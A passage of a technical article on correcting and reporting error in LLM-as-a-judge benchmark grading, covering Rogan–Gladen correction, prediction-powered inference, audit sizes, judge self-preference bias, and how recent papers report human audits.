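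The corrected figure also depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 97% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would be zero, and at 99% it would be 2.2%. Estimating the specificity to within one point takes about 750 hand-graded honest responses. Having people read all 300 flagged responses and a random sample of the rest is usually better. If they confirm 102 of the flags and find no deception in 300 unflagged responses, then by the rule of three there are at most about 97 missed cases among the other 9,700. The true rate is then between about 1% and 2%, and the whole check takes 600 readings.

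### How uncertain the corrected score is

The corrected score depends on three estimates: the raw score, the sensitivity and the specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* combines their uncertainties in one formula:

variance = [raw(1 − raw)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J².

Here θ is the corrected score, n is the number of responses in the benchmark run, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct responses in the audit. The 95% interval is the corrected score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

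If the earlier raw score of 62% comes from 2,000 responses, and the audit covers 100 wrong and 100 correct ones, the interval is 61.2% ± 4.8 points. The audit contributes 73% of the variance, so running the judge on even a million responses would only reduce the margin to 4.1 points. The paper's full method also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when calculating each audit rate, which helps in small samples. Here it gives 56.3% to 66.5%, almost the same as the simple version.

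The researchers simulated this for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test responses and 200 audited ones. Their interval contained the true score close to 95% of the time at every true score they tried. An ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained the true score, except near the crossover.

They also estimate that this judge needs about 200 hand labels for an interval narrower than 0.1, or 10 percentage points, when the raw score is 30%. That case is unusually easy because this judge passes 30% of wrong answers, so a raw score of 30% corresponds to a true score of zero, and the method cuts off the half of the interval below zero. Even so, 200 looks optimistic. With 100 labels of each kind, the paper's formula gives an interval from 0 to 0.13, and narrowing it to less than 0.1 takes about 360 labels. For a raw score of 60%, where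 nothing is cut off, it takes about 640.

Dividing by J² makes the corrected score much less precise when the judge is poor. Auditors who have graded a random sample by hand could instead ignore the judge and report the share of that sample that passed. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and an unlimited supply of responses, the corrected score is more precise than this share only if both rates are above about 85%. At 90%, it is more precise for true scores between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, for true scores between 6% and 94%. The correction therefore helps least with rare behaviours, even though their scores need correcting most.

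### Prediction-powered inference

A second method estimates the bias directly, without using sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning system. In a benchmark, the predictions are the grader's verdicts.

Suppose that a judge passes 62% of 2,000 responses. People grade another 200, drawn at random from the same pool, and find 122 correct. The judge makes 8 false acceptances and 6 false rejections among those 200. The calculation has four steps:

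1. Average the judge's verdicts on the 2,000 responses, which gives 62%.
2. Measure how much higher the judge scored the hand-graded sample than people did. This is (8 − 6)/200, or 1 point. Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the rectifier.
3. Subtract the rectifier from the average, which gives 61%.
4. Calculate the margin as 1.96 × √(variance of the difference/200 + variance of the verdicts/2,000). The difference is 1 for a false acceptance, −1 for a false rejection and 0 otherwise.

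The difference between the judge's grade and the human grade has a variance of 0.07, compared with 0.24 for the human grades. It is lower because the judge is usually right, so most of the differences are zero. The same number of human grades therefore gives a more precise estimate of the judge's bias than of the benchmark score directly.

A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) gives the judge's verdicts a weight, estimated from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. In this example the best weight is 0.78. All the methods give the same estimate here, but their margins differ:

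| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 61% | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 61% | ±4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 61% | ±4.2 points |
| *PPI++* | 61% | ±3.9 points |

The order of the last three is expected from theory. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples the basic prediction-powered estimate never has a larger variance than the Rogan–Gladen one, if the audited responses and the rest come from the same population. With the best weight, *PPI++* has the smallest variance any standard method can reach for pass-or-fail verdicts.

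How much this matters depends on the judge. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. They used 10% of the votes as human labels and calculated 90% intervals for the win rates. The *PPI++* intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals were nearly useless at 0.76 to 0.96 wide. But the two judges had J values of only 0.14 to 0.46. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so these judges added essentially nothing under any method.

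*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) points out that the basic method can also do worse than human grades alone. When people grade only a small fraction of the responses, the basic method helps only if the difference between judge and human varies less than the human grades do. In the deception example, the variance is 0.021 for the difference and 0.011 for the human grades, so the basic method would widen the interval. *PPI++* would reduce the judge's weight to about a third. However, its guarantee holds only for large samples, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) doesn't report corrected results for fewer than 15 human labels.

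### Reusing an old audit

Prediction-powered inference needs an audit sample that represents the responses being scored. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* argues for the Rogan–Gladen correction because audits often don't meet this condition, as researchers reuse one set of human-labeled responses for new models with different true scores.

Subtracting the rectifier can make a score less accurate when the audit and test sets have different true scores. Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 is audited on responses of which half are correct. It passes 52.5% of them, so the rectifier is 2.5 points. If a new model's true score is 90%, the judge gives it a raw score of 86.5%. Subtracting the old rectifier gives 84%, which is further from the truth, while Rogan–Gladen gives (0.865 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 90%. In the paper's simulations, too, Rogan–Gladen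 stayed unbiased when the true scores differed, while prediction-powered inference did not.

Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may change if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot, or if someone edits the judge's instructions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that was given a few example verdicts to follow. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's pass rate rose to 29.5 points above the human consensus on one dataset and 19.5 points on another. When most were rejections, the rate stayed within 2.5 points of the consensus. An audit therefore applies only to the judge with the instructions it had when it was audited.

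In most benchmark studies, all the responses exist before the audit begins, so the auditor can draw a random sample from each model's responses. Prediction-powered inference is then the better choice, because random sampling satisfies its assumptions. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when new responses keep arriving and nobody can keep labeling them, though it is wise to check a few. Neither method helps if auditors skip responses they find too long or too hard. Song and colleagues show that when the chance of getting a label depends on the true answer, every method they tested is biased, including using human labels alone.

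### How many responses people need to grade

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses this reasoning to plan how large an audit should be. Kim proposes that the judge grade everything, people grade a random sample, and the final estimate use both sets of grades. Kim argues against the common practice of measuring agreement once, declaring the judge good enough and discarding the human grades.

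The planner starts with n*, the number of human grades that would give the desired precision without a judge. If the judge grades N responses and people also grade a fraction π of them, the precision is the same when

σ²/n* = (1/N) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ²(1 − R²)].

Here σ² is the variance of the human grades and R² is the share of that variance that the judge's grades can predict. The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people graded all N responses. The second is the penalty for relying on the judge for the rest. Since σ² cancels, the number of human grades is

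n = πN = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

In Kim's example, the target is the precision of 200 human grades, and a judge with an R² of 0.70 grades 2,000 responses. The formula gives 2,000 × 0.30 / (10 − 0.70) = 64.5, so 65 human grades combined with the judge's grades are about as precise as 200 human grades alone. Judging more responses soon helps little, because the number of human grades needed can never fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

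R² is much lower than percent agreement. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it is the square of the correlation between judge and human. The grader in the invented audit agreed with people 92.5% of the time and has an R² of 0.72, close to the R² in Kim's example. The deception judge is right about 98% of the time but has an R² of only 0.30, because almost all its correct verdicts are easy. With that R², it would reduce the number of human grades needed by at most 30%.

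Auditors usually have to estimate R² from a small pilot, and Kim warns that overestimating it leads to too few human grades. If the true R² in the example were 0.50, the 65 grades would be equivalent to about 126 instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range.

People can also grade more of the responses that the judge handles badly. In one of Kim's examples, the judge grades two groups of 500 responses, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 human grades takes at least 94 grades, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. With a single sampling rate for both groups, it would take about 101. The saving is small, at most 12.9% in the cases Kim tested. A bad split can require far more grades. With 150 from the first group and 45 from the second, the same precision takes 195.

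### Errors that differ between models

A grader's error rates can also differ between the models being compared. Suppose two models both have a true score of 60%, and the grader rejects 5% of the correct answers from each. If it accepts 10% of the first model's wrong answers and 25% of the second's, their raw scores are 61% and 67%, and the second model appears to lead by 6 points.

One possible cause is a judge that favours its own answers or those of related models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on criteria that a program can check. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when they had written the response themselves. The most extreme case was GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of the tests, more than any other judge, but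 it wrongly passed its own failures at 20 times the rate for unrelated models. This may be repeated error rather than favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem while writing a program will probably misunderstand it again while judging. The effect on the benchmark is the same either way, and an overall error rate of 3% would not reveal it.

On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the same study found that self-preference moved scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. These figures are less certain than those from the programming tests because the reference was a majority vote of five language models, not doctors. Using a panel of judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

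A judge may give its own responses high scores because they are better. To separate bias from quality, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 responses from nine models. They predicted each judge's rating from the human rating and the judge's general leniency, with extra terms for responses from the judge itself and from models in its family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own responses higher than the human ratings would predict, and Llama 3 8B rated its own lower. The human ratings were noisy, so these estimates may still include some real differences in quality.

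Another way to separate bias from quality is to compare several judges on the same model's answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used a judge from each of four open model families to compare pairs of answers from those families. The Yi judge preferred Yi's answers 49.7% of the time, 7.6 points more often than the other three judges did (42.1%). The Yi judge's rate alone would not have revealed this bias, because it is close to 50%. All four families showed such a lift, from 3.4 to 8.4 points. No judge graded its own answers, so this was a preference for related models.

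The *Skewed Score* framework from the UK AI Security Institute makes the same kind of comparison inside a general regression. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the model is

log-odds of a pass = baseline + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail. The grader effect measures how lenient a grader is with every model, and the model effect measures how good a model's responses are according to all graders. The grader-by-model effect is whatever those two leave unexplained. For example, suppose people pass 60% of model A's responses and 50% of model B's, while a judge passes 60% of B's. If the judge were equally lenient with both models, in log-odds, it would pass about 69% of A's. If it passes 80%, the extra 11 points suggest that it favours A.

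Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with a human grader and two automated graders, one from each model family being tested. They fit the regression with and without the grader-by-model terms, check which version predicts the data better, and then compare how the two automated graders treat the same model. The method is Bayesian, so each effect comes with a range of plausible values. The ranges suggested that each grader favoured its own family, but overlapped enough that the researchers wanted more data. The data were simulated, so the example is not evidence of how common the bias is. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short guide to the framework, explains that the same approach works for ratings and for counts of mistakes. Every version needs human grades, because comparing two automated graders can show that they disagree about a model but not which of them is right.

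Correction can also make a comparison worse when the judge's error rates differ between models. If researchers audit the judge once and use the same sensitivity and specificity in the Rogan–Gladen correction for both models, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. For any imperfect judge that is better than chance, this enlarges the gap without changing its sign. If uneven errors have put the wrong model ahead, the correction therefore widens its lead.

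Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found exactly this on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Gemma 3 12B truly scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

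| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared audit | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate audits | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| *PPI++*, separate audits | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only *PPI++* found the right direction, but its interval narrowly missed the true value. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A clear difference rules out a shared audit, but failing to find one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On the mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the models were almost tied, with a true gap of 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Separate audits with *PPI++* gave a gap of 0.9 points and an interval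 that included the true value. Separate audits double the number of human labels in a two-model comparison. If J is close to zero for either model, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a better formula.

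## What benchmark papers report from hand-checked samples

The corrections described above need the four counts of the two-by-two table, taken from a random sample of each model's responses. Benchmark papers from 2025 and 2026 seldom report all of this. Many give only a sample size and a few percentages, though a reader can often calculate the counts from those.

### Errors that never reach the score

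*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests Brain Researcher, a system that helps AI agents analyse brain scans. In one benchmark, three LLM judges checked whether the sources an agent cited supported its claims. A citation counted only if at least two judges found full support. With the system, the verified share of the agents' evidence rose from 4.6% to 22.0%.

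The researchers then randomly sampled 20% of the scored results from all their benchmarks (272 items) and checked each recorded verdict by hand. They confirmed 261. The other 11 give an error rate of 4.0%, with a Wilson interval of 2.3% to 7.1%, which the paper does not state.

Only one of these errors changed the score. In that case, the judge found full support where the human found partial support. In nine others, the judge called a source unrelated and the human thought it supported part of the claim, but neither label counts as verified. In another, the judge and the human chose different labels, but again neither counts. Counting only errors that affect the score, the error rate was 1 in 245 citation verdicts, or 0.4%, with an interval of 0.1% to 2.3%.

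That one error is a false acceptance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judges erred on the strict side, so the reported gains are "conservative rather than inflated". But strict errors that never enter the score can't make it conservative. The gain still looks real, because an error rate this low can't explain a 17-point difference, and each of the three judges separately showed a large gain. However, the checker apparently saw the judges' verdicts, so the true error rate may be higher.

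### Two error rates with the wrong denominator

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested whether three models would answer harmful requests in English and Hausa, phrased in different tenses. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked 64.8% of 1,440 responses as unsafe. Two safety experts annotated a random sample of 270. The paper reports these results:

- Agreement: 86.7%, or 234 of 270
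- Precision, the share of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts that the experts confirmed: 94.4%
- False positive rate: 3.7%
- False negative rate: 9.6%

"Positive" means unsafe here, so a false positive is a false rejection and a false negative is a false acceptance. The false negative rate of 9.6% and the false positive rate of 3.7% are both shares of all 270 responses, whereas a false negative rate is normally the share of unsafe responses that the judge misses. The paper reports 26 missed responses, which is 9.6% of 270. The other 10 of the 36 disagreements make up 3.7% of 270.

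The precision supplies the remaining counts. If the judge flagged T unsafe responses correctly and 10 safe ones wrongly, then T / (T + 10) = 94.4%. Allowing for rounding, T is between 167 and 170. Taking 167 gives this table:

| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 167 | 10 | 177 |
| Judge: safe | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| Total | 193 | 77 | 270 |

The usual rates follow:

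- False acceptances: 26 / 193 = 13.5% of unsafe responses (interval 9.4% to 19.0%)
- False rejections: 10 / 77 = 13.0% of safe responses (interval 7.2% to 22.3%)

The other possible values of T also put both rates between 13.0% and 13.5%. The judge is about as likely to misjudge a safe response as an unsafe one, and it misses about 1 violation in 7. Said and Sani comment instead that it "is rarely too strict" and misses 1 violation in 10. False positives looked rare because the sample contained few safe responses.

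The rebuilt table also gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.692 between the judge and the human labels, the same value the paper reports for agreement between the two experts. This could be a coincidence, but more likely the reported figure describes the judge, in which case the paper doesn't say how well the experts agreed with each other.

### When a score is a lower bound

Said and Sani also conclude that their attack success rates, the shares of responses the judge marked unsafe, are "conservative lower bounds". This is true if the judge misses unsafe responses more often than it flags safe ones. In the sample of 270 responses, it missed 26 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones, so its rate was 5.9 percentage points too low (95% interval 1.6 to 10.2). The audit therefore supports the claim for the overall rate of 64.8%.

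It doesn't support the claim for every rate in the paper. This judge's crossover is at about 50% unsafe responses, and it overstates rates below that. The Rogan–Gladen correction shows the effect, if the judge's error rates are the same in every condition:

| Responses | Reported unsafe | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64.8% | 70.5% |
| Past tense | 84.4% | 97.1% |
| Future tense | 42.8% | 40.5% |
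| Claude 4.5 Opus, Hausa, future tense | 23.3% | 14.1% |

The paper makes a separate lower-bound claim about Gemini 3 Pro, which the Gemini judge might favour because the two models are related. On a subset of 150 responses from the three models, the Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% of them safe. If each model supplied 50 responses, as the round percentages suggest, the gap is four responses. The gap can't show which judge was right, and the paper doesn't break down the experts' labels by model, so readers can't use the labels for Gemini 3 Pro to check.

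*BrainTRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about brain scans, gives much stronger evidence that the judge's error count is a lower bound. Two neuroradiologists graded 60 reasoning steps without seeing the judge's output or each other's grades. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that the judge flagged 15 critical errors, all of which both experts confirmed. The experts found 31 and 28 critical errors, so the judge missed about half. Its count is almost certainly too low for these 60 steps, though they came from only ten patients.

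In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, the automated judge overcounted vulnerable responses. It put their share at 54.9%, compared with 29.7% in the final human labels. False positives made up 25.9% of all responses and false negatives only 0.7%. It would therefore have been wrong to treat 54.9% as a lower bound on the assumption that automated judges overlook harm.

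To show that a reported rate is a lower bound, researchers therefore need to hand-check a random sample of the responses behind that rate and count the grader's misses and wrong flags. The confidence interval for misses minus wrong flags must stay above zero. A simpler way to get a lower bound is to have people read every flagged response, as in the deception example, and count only those they confirm.

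### Samples with too many failures

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, looked for prompts that only occasionally lead a model to produce harmful text. They used AIRBench, a safety benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One of them graded 200 responses, 100 from each of two models, without seeing the judge's labels. Agreement was 80.0%, and the published figures imply these counts:

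| | Human: failure | Human: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: failure | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Judge: acceptable | 23 | 87 | 110 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

If the sample were random, the 40 errors would give an interval of 15% to 26% for the error rate, but it probably wasn't random. The judge marked 45% of the sampled responses as failures, compared with only 7.5% of Qwen 2.5 7B's responses and 0.63% of Gemma 3n E4B's in the main experiments. A random 100 responses from each model would have included about 8 failures in total, but the sample had 90. The paper doesn't explain how the 200 responses were selected.

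The error rates in the table can't hold for the full experiments, because the judge wrongly failed 16% of the acceptable responses in the sample but failed only 0.63% of all Gemma's responses. The false passes are more worrying. If the sampled passes are typical, 21% of the responses that the judge passed are really failures, and Qwen's failure rate is about 25% instead of 7.5%. But the sampled passes may well not be typical, since the sample could have come from unusually difficult prompts.

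The main result depends on much rarer errors. A prompt counts as a hidden failure if the judge passes five responses to it, then fails at least one of 150 new ones. Because each prompt has 150 chances to fail, wrongly failing 1 acceptable response in 3,900 would be enough to produce all 214 of Gemma's hidden failures if errors were independent. An audit of 200 responses is too small to detect such a rate. Reading the failed responses behind those 214 prompts would have been a better use of the time.

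Broadwater and Broadwater conclude more cautiously that the audit supports using the judge for pass-or-fail grading. The judge matched the human only 49% of the time on AIRBench's three-level scale, so they didn't use it to grade on that scale.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) studied ways to make a model say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer, and graded the model's answers by exact match. The audit covered 150 responses, 75 from each of two sets of trivia and search questions, stratified by the automatic verdict and by which methods had shown the answer. ChatGPT proposed the labels, and one person reviewed them all.

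In the stratified sample from Terven and colleagues, a reviewer found that all 64 responses passed by exact match were correct and all 24 abstentions were real. Of the 62 responses that exact match marked wrong, 40 were correct, 19 were wrong and 3 were unclear. Terven and colleagues state that these counts don't estimate the error rate on the full test sets, because the sample was stratified. The reviewer didn't see the exact-match verdicts but was reviewing ChatGPT's suggestions, so the labels may lean towards those suggestions.

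Some samples consist entirely of difficult cases. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and excessive agreement in Gemini models, selected 73 responses on which the judge's repeated votes varied widely. The paper treats the human labels only as a consistency check on the judge, which is sensible for such a sample.

### Checks without human graders

Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, checked their automated grader against fixed rules and graded no verdicts by hand. Their benchmark contains mathematics problems from Korea's university entrance exam, and GPT-5 judges whether a model's final answer equals the key. Fixed rules can also make this comparison for the 227 problems with whole-number answers. The rules found a final answer in 70,431 (74.1%) of the 95,072 runs on those problems, and agreed with GPT-5 on 99.31% of the answers they found. GPT-5 accepted 351 answers that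 the rules rejected, and rejected 132 that the rules accepted.

Park and colleagues see no systematic tendency in these disagreements, although the split is quite uneven. The rules may have caused most of that imbalance. Two rules that guess which number in a long response is the final answer produced 463 of the 483 disagreements. If such a rule picks an intermediate number, it marks a correct response wrong, and the judge looks lenient for accepting it. On the 44,982 runs where the final answer was unmistakable, the judge and the rules disagreed only 20 times.

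An ordinary confidence interval would add little here, because the researchers compared every run that the rules could parse. The main uncertainty is about the runs that the rules couldn't parse and the 112 problems whose answers are not whole numbers. Many of those answers are fractions or expressions, which are the reason for using a judge. The check is stronger evidence for the paper's main comparison, between models with and without extra time to reason, because agreement on unmistakable answers was 99.95% to 99.96% in both settings, while the differences in accuracy are often tens of percentage points.

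*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) made a similar comparison on 1,770 outcomes. Its judge agreed with strict string matching on 96.6%, and most disagreements were responses the string matcher couldn't parse. When the simpler grader causes most of the disagreements, as in both of these studies, the agreement rate understates the judge's accuracy on the cases tested.

Comparing two LLM judges is less informative than checking grades by hand, because the judges can make the same mistakes. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of factual recall, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. The researchers examined the disagreements by hand and concluded that their results don't depend on the choice of judge. That conclusion is reasonable for these two judges, but examining disagreements can't reveal answers that both misjudged in the same way.

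*SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark on research misconduct, used two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which agreed with each other on 96.3% of responses. Three people then labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each way of phrasing the request. GPT-5.5 matched the human majority on 90.8% of them and Claude on 91.5%. If the sample is typical, the judges were both wrong on at least about 7% of responses, and comparing them with each other would have missed most of their errors.

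Claude's slightly higher figure covers only 973 of the 1,000 responses, because Claude returned no valid verdict on the other 27. Counting missing verdicts as errors gives 89.0% for Claude and 90.5% for GPT-5.5, which reverses their order.

### Rerunning results with corrected labels

An agreement rate doesn't show whether grading errors affect a paper's conclusions. Some researchers, including Knight and colleagues, test this directly by replacing the automated grades with the human labels and recalculating the results.

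*KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, corrected the judge errors found in an audit of five models and ranked the models again. The new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.80 with the old one, which means that one of the ten possible pairs changed order. The leader stayed first. The check covered only the audited subset, so it doesn't show whether the order of all ten models in the benchmark's full ranking would hold.

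*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a judge called JEV with GPT-6 on 240 answers from a benchmark of made-up facts, and their ranking reversed after people corrected 28 labels. On the benchmark's own labels, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 scored 86.7%. On the corrected labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 scored 98.3%. The paper warns that the audit was selective, so the corrected scores are not independent proof that GPT-6 is better, but they do show that the original 0.8-point lead was not evidence that JEV is better.

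Terven and colleagues also reran their main comparison, using a score that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. On the trivia questions, their best method led by 0.0183 before the correction and 0.0180 after it, and the 99% interval excluded zero both times. On the search questions, the lead shrank from 0.0188 to between 0.0148 and 0.0158, depending on how they counted the unclear cases. The 99% interval excluded zero before the correction, but afterwards the range that covered all the unclear cases included zero.

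The rerun changed labels only for the 150 reviewed responses, so correct answers that exact matching had rejected elsewhere still counted as errors. The results were therefore likely to change little whatever the grader's true error rate, which makes the rerun weaker evidence than it appears. A weighted estimate, or prediction-powered inference with weights for the strata, would have adjusted for grading errors in the unread responses too.

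*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) studies AI tutors that give in to students' mistakes. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which two automated judges disagreed and marked 520 as sycophantic. They also reviewed a random 100 cases on which the judges agreed, and changed 10 from a pass to sycophantic. In every case they reviewed, the human label replaced the judges' labels.

This fixed the disagreements but only 10 of the errors among the agreements. Only the random sample of 100 revealed those errors, and it implies that about 10% of the unread agreements are wrong in the same way, with an interval of 5.5% to 17.4%. The final sycophancy rates are therefore probably too low.

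For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, one author labelled 420 items without seeing the automated scores. The human and automated labels differed on 42 items. The paper counts only one of these as a labelling error, and correcting it changed the main measure from 0.170 to 0.161. It attributes many of the other disagreements to ambiguous items or faulty extraction of the model's answer. But faulty extraction also produces wrong verdicts, and since one correction moved the measure by 0.009, it would be useful to know how much correcting the others would change it.

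Researchers can also check their results without correcting individual labels. *BrokenMath* (2025), which tests whether models try to prove false theorems, replaced its GPT-5-mini judge with Grok 4 Fast and got almost identical scores. Grok 4 Fast agreed with 96% of the human labels when these were reduced to pass or fail, so the similar scores are better evidence than agreement between two unchecked judges. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), which tested whether models admit to being AI, recalculated its disclosure rates under a range of plausible judge error rates. It warns that these error rates aren't estimates for the whole study, because the judge's predictions helped determine which responses people labelled.

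Researchers can rerun a grader quickly if they have saved the responses. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, generating the responses took hours of computing, but grading them again after a string-matching bug took about 1,000 judge calls per model and a few minutes.

### Error limits in recent benchmarks

Few of these papers set a threshold before the audit. Terven and colleagues did, requiring an earlier judge to agree with the expected answers on at least 90% of a set of artificial test cases. It agreed on 44 of 56, or 79%, and they didn't use it.

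*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) used an automated evaluator even though, by the paper's own account, its error was above the benchmark's target. The evaluator marked 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. At those rates, a system that gave hazardous responses 10% of the time would appear to do so 42.5% of the time. The paper warns readers not to treat the unsafe-response rates as precise, and grades systems relative to a fixed reference instead. This removes much of the error if the evaluator makes errors at the same rates on every system. If it doesn't, the ranking can be wrong too, as in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen.

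A limit is also of little use if the sample is too small to test it. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports that all 40 sampled verdicts matched, but notes that the true disagreement rate could still be about 7%. The study needed to rule out rates near 0.5%. The verdicts used for comparison also came from another model, and the sample didn't test whether the grader had rejected findings correctly.

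*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) planned its sample around a 5% limit on the share of transcripts that show a flaw, and allowed for reviewers missing half of the flaws. At a true rate of 5%, these reviewers would notice a flaw in only 2.5% of transcripts. They would therefore need to check about 119 transcripts and find no flaws to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, compared with 59 if they caught every flaw. Audits of graders could make the same allowance for human mistakes.

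### What the papers leave out

The five audits described in most detail above have different gaps:

| Audit | Interval for the error rate | Direction of errors | Rates per model | Grader's verdict hidden | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Apparently not | No |
| Said and Sani | No | Yes, as shares of all responses | No | Not stated | No |
| Park and colleagues | No | Yes | No, but by reasoning setting | Does not apply | No |
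| Broadwater and Broadwater | Only for the three-level scale | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Terven and colleagues | No | Yes | No, but by dataset | Yes, but ChatGPT's suggestions visible | Only for an earlier judge |

Missing confidence intervals matter most for small samples. *PersistBench* (2026), which studies the harms of long-term memory in chatbots, compared its judge with human labels on 50 responses from its sycophancy test and found 78% agreement. If those responses were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's error rate would be 13% to 35%. The reported precision and recall imply that the judge passed 6 of 31 sycophantic responses and failed 5 of 19 acceptable ones. The paper describes the threshold as well calibrated, but 11 errors are limited evidence for that.

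Missing per-model rates are harder for readers to make up for. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) drew 100 random items for each of three scenarios, all from DeepSeek-V3. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 98.4% in debates, 86.4% on ethical questions and 81.0% on questions with a false premise. If the judge's accuracy varies this much between scenarios, it could also vary between models, which can't be checked with an audit of only one model.

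*MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, is one of two papers that report much more. It gives an error rate of 3.8% per grading criterion, with an interval of 2.4% to 5.4%. The interval is calculated by resampling whole tasks, so errors that cluster within tasks widen it. The errors consist of 2.4% false acceptances and 1.4% false rejections, so the grader raised the share of criteria passed by about one percentage point. Unlike Said and Sani, *MKA* specifies that these are shares of all criteria and gives the conditional rates separately.

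*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives both error rates for each subject area, with Wilson intervals and the underlying counts. Its reviewers also relabelled all 84 disagreements without seeing the original label or the grader's verdict. In 18 cases the first human label had been wrong, which left 58 missed jailbreaks and 8 false alarms. The reviewers didn't recheck any of the agreements, so the final error rates are probably a little too low.

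## Tests of whether a grader agrees with people as well as people agree with each other

Many researchers measure how often people agree with each other on the same responses, and accept the grader if it agrees with people about as often. They do this instead of setting an error limit in advance because human agreement indicates what is achievable. An agreement rate of 85% is poor for checking sums against a key, but may be the best anyone can do when choosing the better of two essays.

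In terms of error rates, the standard requires a grader to be as accurate as one typical annotator. Suppose that every response has one right verdict, that each person gets it wrong at a rate e and the grader at a rate j, and that all these errors are independent. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

human–human agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

grader–human agreement = (1 − e)(1 − j) + ej.

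The two are equal when j = e. If people err on 3% of responses, they agree with each other 94% of the time, so the standard is demanding. If they err on 18%, they agree only 70% of the time, and a grader that is wrong on almost one response in five meets the standard. Reference labels are usually more accurate than one person's labels because they come from several people who have settled their disagreements. A grader can therefore match a typical annotator and still have a high error rate in an audit.

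### MT-Bench and GDPval

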